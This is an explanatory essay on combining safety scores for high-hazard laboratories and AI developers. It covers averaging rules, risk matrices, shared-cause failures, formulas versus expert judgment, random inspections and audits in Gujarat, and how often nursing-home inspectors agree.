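An average can hide a very weak item, since scores of 100, 100 and 10 average 70, the same as three scores of 70. That is how a national laboratory could get a C in safety without losing any of its fee under the Department of Energy's formula. Averaging is still common, and the AI Safety Index averages each frontier AI developer's grades. The table compares averaging with three alternatives. One of these, the veto rule, fails any laboratory with an item below 50 and otherwise takes the average.

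| Item scores | Average | Minimum | Veto below 50 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 10 | 70 | 10 | Fail | 10 |
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 34 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 | Fail | 6 |
| 100, 100, 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Using the lowest item score as the grade exposes the weak item, but gives a laboratory with three 70s no credit for raising two of them to 100. It also lets one badly measured item decide the grade. A veto can avoid some of these problems if it applies only to a few essential items, but somebody has to choose those items and defend a cut-off at which 49 fails and 51 passes. Multiplying the scores penalises a low score on any item, but it is harsh on long checklists, since a laboratory that scores 95% on each of 20 items gets about 36% overall.

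Whether to use the average score or the lowest depends on how the precautions fit together. Suppose three devices work independently, and their scores are their chances of working: 99%, 99% and 10%. If a safe shutdown needs all three, it succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10, or about 10%, so the average of 69% is far too high. If any one device is enough, the shutdown fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009%, so the weak device hardly matters and the minimum of 10% is far too low.

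None of these rules can distinguish Alder from Birch, because their item scores are identical and any formula gives the same result for the same inputs. An expert who had only the score sheet couldn't distinguish them either. A rater has to find out how the barriers are connected before any method of combining the scores can account for those connections.

### Grading hazards one at a time

Many organisations grade hazards with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It may give very different risks the same rating, or give a smaller risk a higher rating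 than a larger one.

Risk matrices give the worst results when severe hazards are rare and frequent ones are mild. Suppose a matrix measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a hazard medium if it is high on one scale and low if it is high on neither. Suppose also that each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.10 and severity 0.65 is rated medium, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.40 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so a laboratory would set better priorities by choosing at random. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes another of Cox's examples, on fuel leaks, in which a matrix from a US military standard also ranks the smaller risk higher.

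Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether this happens in practice, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition for Cox's worst case. The low category covered a 1,000-fold range of risk. But every real infection in the medium category was a larger risk than those in the low one, and a reversal appeared only when the researchers added points generated from a fitted curve. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. This is modest reassurance for high-hazard research, because the transfusion data contained no high or very high risks.

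A matrix has a simpler fault where risks interact: the assessor enters hazards one by one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which warns that users cannot combine the risks in a matrix, so no number of low risks counts as a medium one. At Birch, an assessor would enter three barrier failures, each unlikely and each mild because two other barriers remain. The matrix would include the loss of all three only if she had already thought of it.

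Working down a priority list from the top can also fail to select the best set of repairs when their benefits are correlated, as Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. For example, suppose Birch can afford two of three upgrades and needs only one of them to work. Upgrades A and B each have a 90% chance of working, but the same contractor would install both, and they would succeed or fail together. Upgrade C, from another firm, has an independent 85% chance. A and B rank highest individually, but buying them leaves a 10% chance that neither works. Buying A and C reduces that chance to 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%.

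### More combinations than anyone can check

Adding the dangerous combinations to the checklist as items of their own would mean examining every combination first. Most will be harmless, but an assessor can't tell which before she looks. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 37 questions in IEC 61508 have 666 pairs and the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied to AI developers have 2,080. At ten minutes a pair, the 2,080 pairs would take her nearly nine working weeks. The same 65 criteria have 43,680 combinations of three, which would take about three and a half years at the same rate.

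An assessor has less to check if she lists the causes that checklist items share instead of every combination of items. Rausand and Lundteigen give ten examples of coupling factors, including shared software, procedures, maintenance staff and location. Checking 65 items against ten factors takes 650 short answers, and that number grows only in proportion to the length of the checklist. A contractor whose name appears three times will stand out, however many combinations there are. But this method finds only shared causes, so it can miss unrelated events that are dangerous together.

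Suppose a laboratory's doors unlock and swing open when the fire alarm sounds, and technicians may switch off the exhaust fan for an hour's maintenance as long as the doors are shut. Each arrangement is sensible and would pass an inspection on its own. But if the alarm sounds during that hour, laboratory air drifts into the corridor as everyone leaves through it.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that two or more small failures can interact in ways that designers, procedures and training could not anticipate. He identified two conditions that make this dangerous. One is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents* defines as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between parts of a system. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can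 step in. Where both are present, he considered occasional accidents inevitable, and in that sense normal.

Perrow also warned that extra alarms and backups add complexity and may help to create new kinds of accident. A rating system that gives points for every safeguard could then encourage a laboratory to add safeguards that raise its grade but make it more dangerous. His theory can't give assessors a list of interactions to look for, because nobody expects them, but it can suggest that summed scores are least reliable for laboratories with many connections and little time to recover from a mistake. Perrow thought that most systems don't have this kind of complexity, so a plain checklist may be adequate for a storage site with a few locked freezers.

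In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a way to search for interactions. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines must keep the work within safe limits, which requires accurate feedback. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Nothing was broken in the laboratory with the fire doors, for instance. Fault trees, which trace a disaster back through the failures that could produce it, are likely to miss cases like this. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

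The model's hazard analysis is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and the *STPA Primer* presents it as based on systems theory rather than reliability theory. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work, and what feedback they receive. For every control action, she asks whether it would be dangerous if nobody took it, if someone took it in the wrong circumstances, if it came too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. Finally, she works out what could cause each dangerous case. If she asks when it would be dangerous to switch off the fan, she soon identifies the case where the doors are open. At Birch, her diagram would have arrows from one budget holder to all three barriers.

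STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and how each could happen, but no probability or grade, so a regulator can't use it directly to compare laboratories. The result also depends on the analyst, who will miss Birch's problem if she leaves the finance office out of her diagram.

### Whether experts do better

Holistic judgment can help identify risks that interact. An expert on site can ask who services the airlock, and she may learn more about the risk of total failure from the answer than from another hundred item scores. But she also has to estimate how much any connection she finds matters, and people are poor at estimating the chance that several things happen together.

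In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked people whether Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. Professional forecasters made the same error about an international crisis. A detailed story can make a combination of events seem more likely than it is, so an assessor may worry about a dramatic chain of mishaps and overlook the maintenance budget. People make the error less often when researchers ask how many women out of 100 would fit each description.

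People also err in the opposite direction by treating connected things as independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann had participants estimate a number from several reports, some of which drew on the same source. Many participants counted the common source more than once. An assessor at Birch could easily make the same mistake if three managers each assure her that their barrier is sound, but all three rely on the same contractor's certificate.

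A third error is to underestimate risks that the form leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each was. When the researchers removed branches, people assigned too little of their probability to "all other problems", and so did experienced mechanics. None of these experiments tested laboratory inspectors, who may reason better about equipment they know well, although they get little feedback from real disasters.

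It would make sense to use a formula for the multiplication. If an expert judges that about one barrier failure in ten at Birch would come from the contractor, that is an estimate of β, which can be entered into the beta-factor model. Her estimate may be off by a factor of three, but assuming that the barriers fail independently would put the result off by a factor of 1,000.

Panels of experts can repeat the checklist's fault if their members divide the work by specialism. Suppose a cabinet specialist, a ventilation engineer and a security expert visit Birch. Each writes a thorough report on one barrier and gives it a grade, and the chair averages the grades:

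R = [f(cabinet) + g(airflow) + h(airlock)] / 3.

No part of R depends on two barriers at once, however much expertise goes into f, g and h. So the panel would give Alder and Birch the same grade, as the checklist did.

A meeting before the final grade may not reveal how risks interact. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) had small groups choose among candidates for student president. When each member received only some of the facts favouring the best candidate, most groups failed to choose that candidate, because they talked too little about what only one member knew. Birch's panel faces the same problem, because each specialist may know who services her own barrier and have no reason to mention it.

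### What to ask about shared causes

To find the contractor, the rating body has to put the same questions to every specialist and set the answers side by side. For each barrier, an assessor would have to find out who services it, who pays for the work, who checks it, and what power and software the barrier needs. For Birch, part of the result might look like this:

| Barrier | Serviced by | Paid from | Power supply | Checked by |
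|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Contractor X | Maintenance budget | Mains and battery | Biosafety officer |
| Airflow | Contractor X | Maintenance budget | Mains and generator | Building engineer |
| Airlock | Contractor X | Maintenance budget | Mains and battery | Security office |

An assessor can fill in this table without much expertise, and anyone who reads down the columns will notice the repeated contractor and budget. Judging how much each repetition matters is harder. All three barriers also share the mains supply, but that is a small worry if the battery and generator work. The assessor can check this by asking when staff last tested them with the mains switched off. She may also need to ask which technicians the contractors send, since two contractors with different names can send the same one.

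The assessor should then ask the laboratory's managers which single mistake, decision or event could disable more than one barrier, and how they would find out if it happened. They may not know, and a table of shared suppliers would not reveal an interaction like the one between the fire doors and the fan. To find that, she would have to ask how each precaution depends on the others. The rule for servicing the fan works only if the doors are shut, so she would next ask what could open them.

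## Experiments that compare formulas, experts and inspectors

An assessor who knows how a laboratory's barriers depend on one another still has to turn that knowledge into a grade. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts at this kind of task since the 1940s, using outcomes such as student grades, psychiatric diagnoses and job performance. More recently, economists have run field experiments on pollution inspectors and auditors in India. None of these studies involved a catastrophe, so some of their results apply to high-hazard research much better than others.

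### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The formulas generally did as well as the experts or better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that some ten years later Meehl could name only one study that favoured the experts, and that another psychologist immediately disputed it.

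Later reviews of many more studies reached the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996) collected 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that mechanical combination was almost always at least as accurate as holistic judgment. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were about equally accurate, which in practice favours the formula because it takes less work and outsiders can check it.

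A newer review, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. These decisions resemble safety rating in that someone has to combine test scores, records and interviews into one verdict. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

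| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the extra good hires its selection system could bring if it relies on holistic judgment. However, a formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less accurately for the next group. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts predicted neither of them better. Some individual studies favoured the experts. In a 1964 study of 38 students, faculty ratings had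 a correlation of 0.74 with achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

Even the better method, the formula, had a correlation of only 0.44 with job performance. That accounts for about 19% of the variation, so a firm that uses a formula will still hire many people who perform worse than expected.

### Why a consistent rule does better

Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' losses with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. In a simplified form, an expert's accuracy is

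r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ.

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighting of the facts she has, G is how closely her usual weighting resembles the best one, and Rₛ is how consistently she applies her usual weighting from case to case. The full equation has another term for insight that no weighting of the facts captures, but that term was zero or very small in most studies.

An expert with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.5 and Rₛ = 0.7 (invented but plausible values) has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. If a formula applies her usual weights consistently, Rₛ becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.45. Replacing her weights with the best ones adds only another 0.05. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from consistency, which requires no data on outcomes, and the rest comes from fitting the weights to past cases.

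Dawes gathered five sets of data that separate these two sources fairly well. For each set, he compared the judges with a formula that imitated them, formulas that gave each item a random weight in the right direction, and a formula that weighted all items equally. For four of the sets, the comparison also included a formula whose weights were fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
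|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none |

The random weights matched or beat the judges every time. In both sets on student grades the judges were graduate students, so those results are weaker evidence against expert judgment. But professional clinical psychologists made the psychiatric diagnoses, and only 5 of the 29 did better than equal weights.

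Fitted weights were clearly best for the diagnoses, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. Equal weights did slightly better with 90 students and ten measures. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitting weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 cases for each item. By that rule, fitting weights to the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied to 12 AI developers would require between 975 and 1,300 companies with known outcomes.

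Equal weights do well partly because errors in separate items tend to cancel out. If each of M items has a correlation of r with the outcome and c with every other item, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

R = M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × c).

Four weak items with r = 0.2 and c = 0.1 give R = 0.8 / √5.2, or about 0.35. If the items largely repeat one another, so that c = 0.8, R is only 0.22, barely higher than the 0.2 for a single item. This is a reason to worry about the "rater effect" in ESG ratings, where an agency's overall impression influenced its separate scores.

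The exact weights matter less than people expect. If two items are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. Any reasonable weighting will therefore rank most organisations in much the same order. Weights also accounted for little of the disagreement between ESG agencies.

### The broken leg

Meehl also argued that someone should overrule a formula when they learn a decisive fact that it leaves out. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, subject and introversion score to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one, so any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

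The broken leg is a good exception because it is easy to verify, its effect is nearly certain, and it is too rare for the formula to include. An inspector who discovers that builders have disconnected a laboratory's exhaust fan has found a similar exception. Her impression that the director is evasive wouldn't qualify, because people can seem evasive in front of an inspector for many innocent reasons.

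Experts see too many cases as exceptions to a formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that experts who were free to overrule a formula generally did worse than they would have done by always following it. The lens model studies also found that a formula that copies an expert's usual weights typically predicts better than she does, so her departures from those weights must do more harm than good on average.

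But these studies mostly measured accuracy, and a safety regulator cares about how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an inspector lowers 20 ratings that the formula would have left unchanged, and is right about two of them. She has corrected two errors and added 18, so she would have made fewer errors by following the formula. But if each needless downgrade costs $200,000 in delays and each justified one prevents an expected loss of $10 million, her overrides cost $3.6 million and prevent $20 million in expected losses.

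Critics raised a similar objection in 1978, and Dawes replied that most social choices consist of picking the best from a set of alternatives, for which a good ranking is enough. A ranking is enough for admitting students, but licensing laboratories requires deciding whether each one is safe enough, and the best of a bad group may still be too dangerous to operate. The case against overrides is therefore weaker for high-hazard research, at least for overrides that lower a rating. Overrides that raise a rating are harder to justify, because an expert who raises one because she trusts the staff stands to save a little money if she is right and may contribute to a disaster if she is wrong.

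### Scoring items first and judging last

Structured judgment is a compromise in which experts score each item separately and form an overall view only at the end, to keep a first impression from influencing every score. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried it on interviews in the Israeli army, where interviewers' general impressions had barely predicted how recruits would later perform. He had the interviewers ask factual questions and score six traits one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall rating. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the final intuitive rating did too.

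Research on hiring also supports the first step. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by set criteria, have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

The evidence for the last step is weaker. Dawes describes a 1972 study in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died, and the overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long they survived. A formula that used the doctors' codings did predict survival. However, the researcher fitted that formula to survival times, an advantage that no one rating the risk of a catastrophe will have.

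Several of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues used are a fairer test. They come from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates perform exercises, score them on several qualities and agree on an overall rating. In one sample of 141 people, the overall rating correlated 0.16 with job performance, while a plain sum of the scores correlated 0.28. The sum used no outcome data and left out the results of a cognitive ability test that the assessors could see.

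Scoring items separately is therefore well supported, but adding an overall judgment at the end may not improve the result and may even make it worse. A rating body could publish the calculated grade and also have its experts record their overall judgment. If the two differed widely, the experts would have to name the fact that the formula leaves out, which would help to distinguish real exceptions from hunches.

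### What carries over to rare disasters

Consistency should also help in rating laboratories, since its benefit doesn't depend on what is being predicted or how often it happens. An assessor who gives a faulty alarm great weight on Monday and little on Thursday adds noise to her ratings even if no laboratory ever has a disaster.

Dawes describes a case in which expert scores were combined without an outcome to fit the weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the debate had become a fight between advocates of particular bullets. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet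 that the experts rated better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use. The case shows that equal weighting can settle a dispute over weights, but not whether the new bullet hurt fewer people.

Weights fitted to past outcomes can't be used here, because there are no catastrophes to fit them to. Raters could fit weights to small accidents, but a formula that predicts cut fingers well may give too little weight to the exhaust alarm. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that when data are scarce, a panel of experts can set the weights, which a formula then applies. The experts must at least know whether each item makes a laboratory more or less safe. This is usually obvious, but the extra safeguards Perrow warns about are an exception, because a tenth alarm may make a laboratory safer or may confuse the people who have to respond to it.

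Interacting risks are a more serious problem, and Dawes's ellipses show why. The experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse from its size, eccentricity and greyness by multiplying them in pairs and adding the results:

V = ij + jk + ik.

The value therefore depended entirely on interactions, yet a plain sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Sums often handle interactions well in ordinary cases. But an invented laboratory with weaknesses of 9, 0 and 0 has the same sum as one with 3, 3 and 3, although the formula gives the first a value of 0 and the second a value of 27. A method can rank nearly all cases correctly and still fail on the few that combine several weaknesses, which are the cases that matter most in high-hazard research.

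It is also unclear how long a formula would stay accurate. Defenders of judgment say that experts can adapt when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this happening in hiring, and that the main aspects of managers' performance have been stable for decades. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't apply to AI developers, whose work changes within months. Kuncel and colleagues add that a formula still works when the importance of its items changes, unless something that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one. That is some reassurance about existing items, but the formula would still miss a new hazard that none of its items cover.

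Dawes complained that critics always imagined some other expert or outcome for which judgment would beat a formula, but in 25 years had never produced one. Anyone who claims that experts are better at combining scores when disasters are rare has the same burden of proof. But all of these experiments gave both the experts and the formulas a set of facts, and Dawes himself thought that people were much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Inspectors spend much of their time choosing what to look at, and there is evidence from India on how they do this.

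### Random inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 industrial plants in western India. Its pollution limits are fixed numbers, but its regional officers have much discretion over which plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of giving a regulator more inspections but no choice over where they take place.

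The experiment ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered 960 plants with a high potential to pollute. Half continued as before. The other half received extra visits from additional teams, who were given a random list of these plants each morning. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from which group (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*). At the end, independent teams, mainly from university engineering departments, measured the plants' pollution.

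In an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2014, Duflo and colleagues reported that the extra visits raised inspections from 1.40 to 3.24 a year and that citations for violations more than doubled. But the share of pollution readings within the limits rose by only 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 61%, and that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Average pollution fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. The plants that improved were mostly those already close to the limit.

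The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants that polluted at five times the limit or more. In the first year it found 35 of these plants in the group with random visits and 33 in the other group, although the first group had more than twice as many inspections. The extra inspections found almost no additional extreme polluters, apparently because the regulator already knew where most of them were.

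This is also some evidence against capture. If officers had been protecting the worst polluters by staying away from them, random visits should have exposed more of them. However, each extra team had one current and one recently retired member of the board's staff, so their visits would not have revealed leniency shared by the whole board.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose them, so it can't by itself measure the effect of the regulator's discretion. To estimate that effect, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator receives an imprecise signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to achieve the most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In the model, half the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. When they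 simulated the same number of inspections with and without discretion, the inspections the regulator chose cut three times as much pollution as random ones.

The threefold figure therefore comes from a simulation, and no group of plants in the experiment received extra visits that the regulator had chosen. It also depends on assuming that the regulator is trying to reduce pollution. The 2014 version used a different model and measured what inspections cost plants in penalties and new equipment. An average inspection cost a plant about $1,340 in the group with random visits and $2,650 in the other group. That ratio is nearer to two than three and measures something different, but the figure for random visits is again the lower one.

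Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This is compatible with the threefold figure because random visits find few extreme polluters. If 10% of plants are extreme polluters, 100 random visits will reach about ten of them. A regulator that finds three times as many will reach about 30, and its other 70 visits will go to other plants.

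### Auditors whom the plants did not choose

Private auditors might provide better information, but only if they report what they find. Some plants in Gujarat had to submit an annual audit by an auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform to this system. For about half of the 473 eligible plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

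Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, the researchers' report to the trial's funder, concluded that this system encouraged corruption and misreporting. Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

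The audit reform also reduced pollution, by a statistically significant 0.187 standard deviations in the 2014 analysis of both experiments together. The estimate for the extra random inspections was a little over half as large. Plants that received both did no better than plants that received only one, which puzzled the researchers. One of their explanations is that an honest audit adds little to what an inspection has already uncovered.

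The reform combined random assignment, central payment, checks and rewards, so the trial cannot show which of them made auditors honest. It does support the concern in capture theory about auditors whom firms choose and pay. The fault in the old system also lay in the readings themselves, before anyone combined scores. If auditors adjust the readings to suit the client, a formula and an expert will both grade from false numbers.

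### Combining evidence and deciding where to look

Random weights beat judges in Dawes's data and random inspections did badly in Gujarat, but the results don't contradict each other because the studies tested different skills. The studies of prediction tested how well people combine information they already have, while the Gujarat experiment tested how well they decide where to get more. Dawes's random weights used every available fact about each person and counted each one in the right direction, whereas plants for random inspection were chosen without using any facts about them.

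The Indian experiment compared the regulator's choice of plants with random selection, so it also did not show that experts choose better than a formula would. A formula that ranked plants by their last pollution reading and the time since the last visit might have done better than either, but nobody tested one. The regulator had also learned from earlier visits, where it found out fairly soon whether a suspicion was right. An inspector of pathogen laboratories gets similar feedback about lapsed training and faulty doors, but very little about the failures that could start an epidemic, so her sense of where to look is probably good for common lapses and doubtful for rare ones.

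A regulator with nine firms will visit all of them anyway, so it only has to choose which rooms, records and staff to examine at each. An inspector could choose most of these herself and select a fifth at random. The random checks will find fewer problems per hour, but they make the inspection harder for a firm to predict, and only they can show her what she has been overlooking. If she keeps finding faults in the random rooms as serious as those in the rooms she picks, her choices are no better than chance and she needs a different way of making them.

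## Whether inspectors agree with one another

If inspectors would grade the same laboratory differently, its grade depends partly on which one visits. Regulators rarely test whether their inspectors agree. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, attribute this to the cost, the disruption to the organisation inspected, and the fear that defence lawyers would use a bad result in court. They ran such a test in Australian nursing homes and compared the result with studies from the United States. The Australian inspectors, who applied a few broad standards, agreed with one another far more than the American inspectors, who applied many specific rules.

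### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes, negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One required staff to respect residents' dignity and another required a homelike environment. Inspectors had 20 pages of guidance but no set procedure for collecting evidence. American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most were checking over a thousand once state rules were included. At first the Braithwaites were embarrassed by the Australian standards and assured American regulators that these were only a start.

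The test covered 50 homes in two Australian states. A government team of two or three inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home. An experienced nurse inspected the home alone at the same time, so it could not correct faults between inspections. The team and the nurse could not discuss the standards during the visit. Both then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and compared their ratings.

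The two sides gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had explained their reasons to each other. Their total scores for all 31 standards correlated at 0.93 before this discussion and 0.96 after it. About half of the disagreements arose because they had collected different information, and half because they interpreted a standard differently.

Some agreement is due to chance. If two inspectors each rate a random 90% of homes "met", they will agree 82% of the time. But 12 of the 31 standards were each met by fewer than half of the homes, and the inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes.

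The American studies compared the faults that two teams found in the same homes.

| American study | Homes | Time between visits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of all the faults |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all the faults |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

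In Tennessee, the second team found twice as many faults as the first. Repairs between visits should have left it fewer to find, so they can't explain the low figures.

Professionals could rate quality in American homes consistently. Researchers in Wisconsin wrote their own measure with just 11 criteria, and pairs of professionals who used it reached a reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on that measure had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of citations from government inspectors.

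### How precise rules can make a rating less reliable

The Braithwaites call their explanation a reliability paradox, in which making parts of the law more precise can make the law as a whole less reliable. When a home fails a vague standard that a similar home has passed, its trade association reasonably complains and asks for tighter wording. Consumer groups want the same, because they think vague standards are unenforceable. Legislators split the standard in two, and later split each half again. Each new rule may be easier to apply than the old standard, but inspectors now have many more rules to check in a limited time.

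Inspectors cope by skipping rules, and different inspectors skip different ones. A pharmacist tends to find faults with drugs, and a sanitarian faults with hygiene. One inspector told the Braithwaites that her team never used most of the state's rules and used about 10% of them repeatedly. When a team found a problem, it searched for a rule to record it under, and might find three that fit, or none. The team leader then marked all the remaining rules as met, often when nobody had checked them. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because the home's food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those rules.

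An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two inspectors can each check only 200 of 1,000 rules, choose them independently at random, and never make a mistake on a rule they check. Each then has a 20% chance of finding any given breach. Both find it 4% of the time and at least one finds it 36% of the time, so their lists of breaches overlap by 4/36, or 11%. Now suppose they have 31 broad standards, check all of them, and each independently miss one breach in ten. Both find a given breach 81% of the time and at least one finds it 99% of the time, so their lists overlap by 82%.

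A long rulebook also gives inspectors more discretion, although legislators usually add rules to reduce it. An inspector who has several rules to choose from can record the same problem as a trivial fault, a serious one or a repeat offence, depending on how hard she thinks the home has been trying. The Australian teams had to go through all 31 standards together, list the good and bad evidence for each, gather evidence where they had none, and explain every rating to the home's managers.

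The Braithwaites also attribute the Australian inspectors' agreement partly to their freedom in collecting evidence. Two nurses who can each follow their own leads may discover the same neglect by different routes. When a New York inspector watched a bedsore being treated and noticed that the treatment was poor, evaluators recorded a departure from the protocol, which called only for reading the patient's chart. Concentrating on residents' views also helped, because inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food even if they never agree on what good food is.

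Random sampling of residents caused trouble in the American system until regulators dropped it in 1990. Inspectors secretly added residents whose problems they had noticed, and four nurses once spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample. Random checks in a laboratory would need a much simpler procedure, such as drawing room numbers from a hat.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

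The Braithwaites accept that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and had flaws. The two countries' figures also measure different things. The Australian percentages count every rating, including agreement that a home met a standard, while the American ones count only faults. Suppose two teams each cite 20 of 500 rules and have five citations in common. They agree on 5 of the 35 faults cited by either team, or 14%, but they give the same rating on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. The American system could therefore have scored very well on the Australian measure. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, is a fairer guide. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and in this example it is only 0.22.

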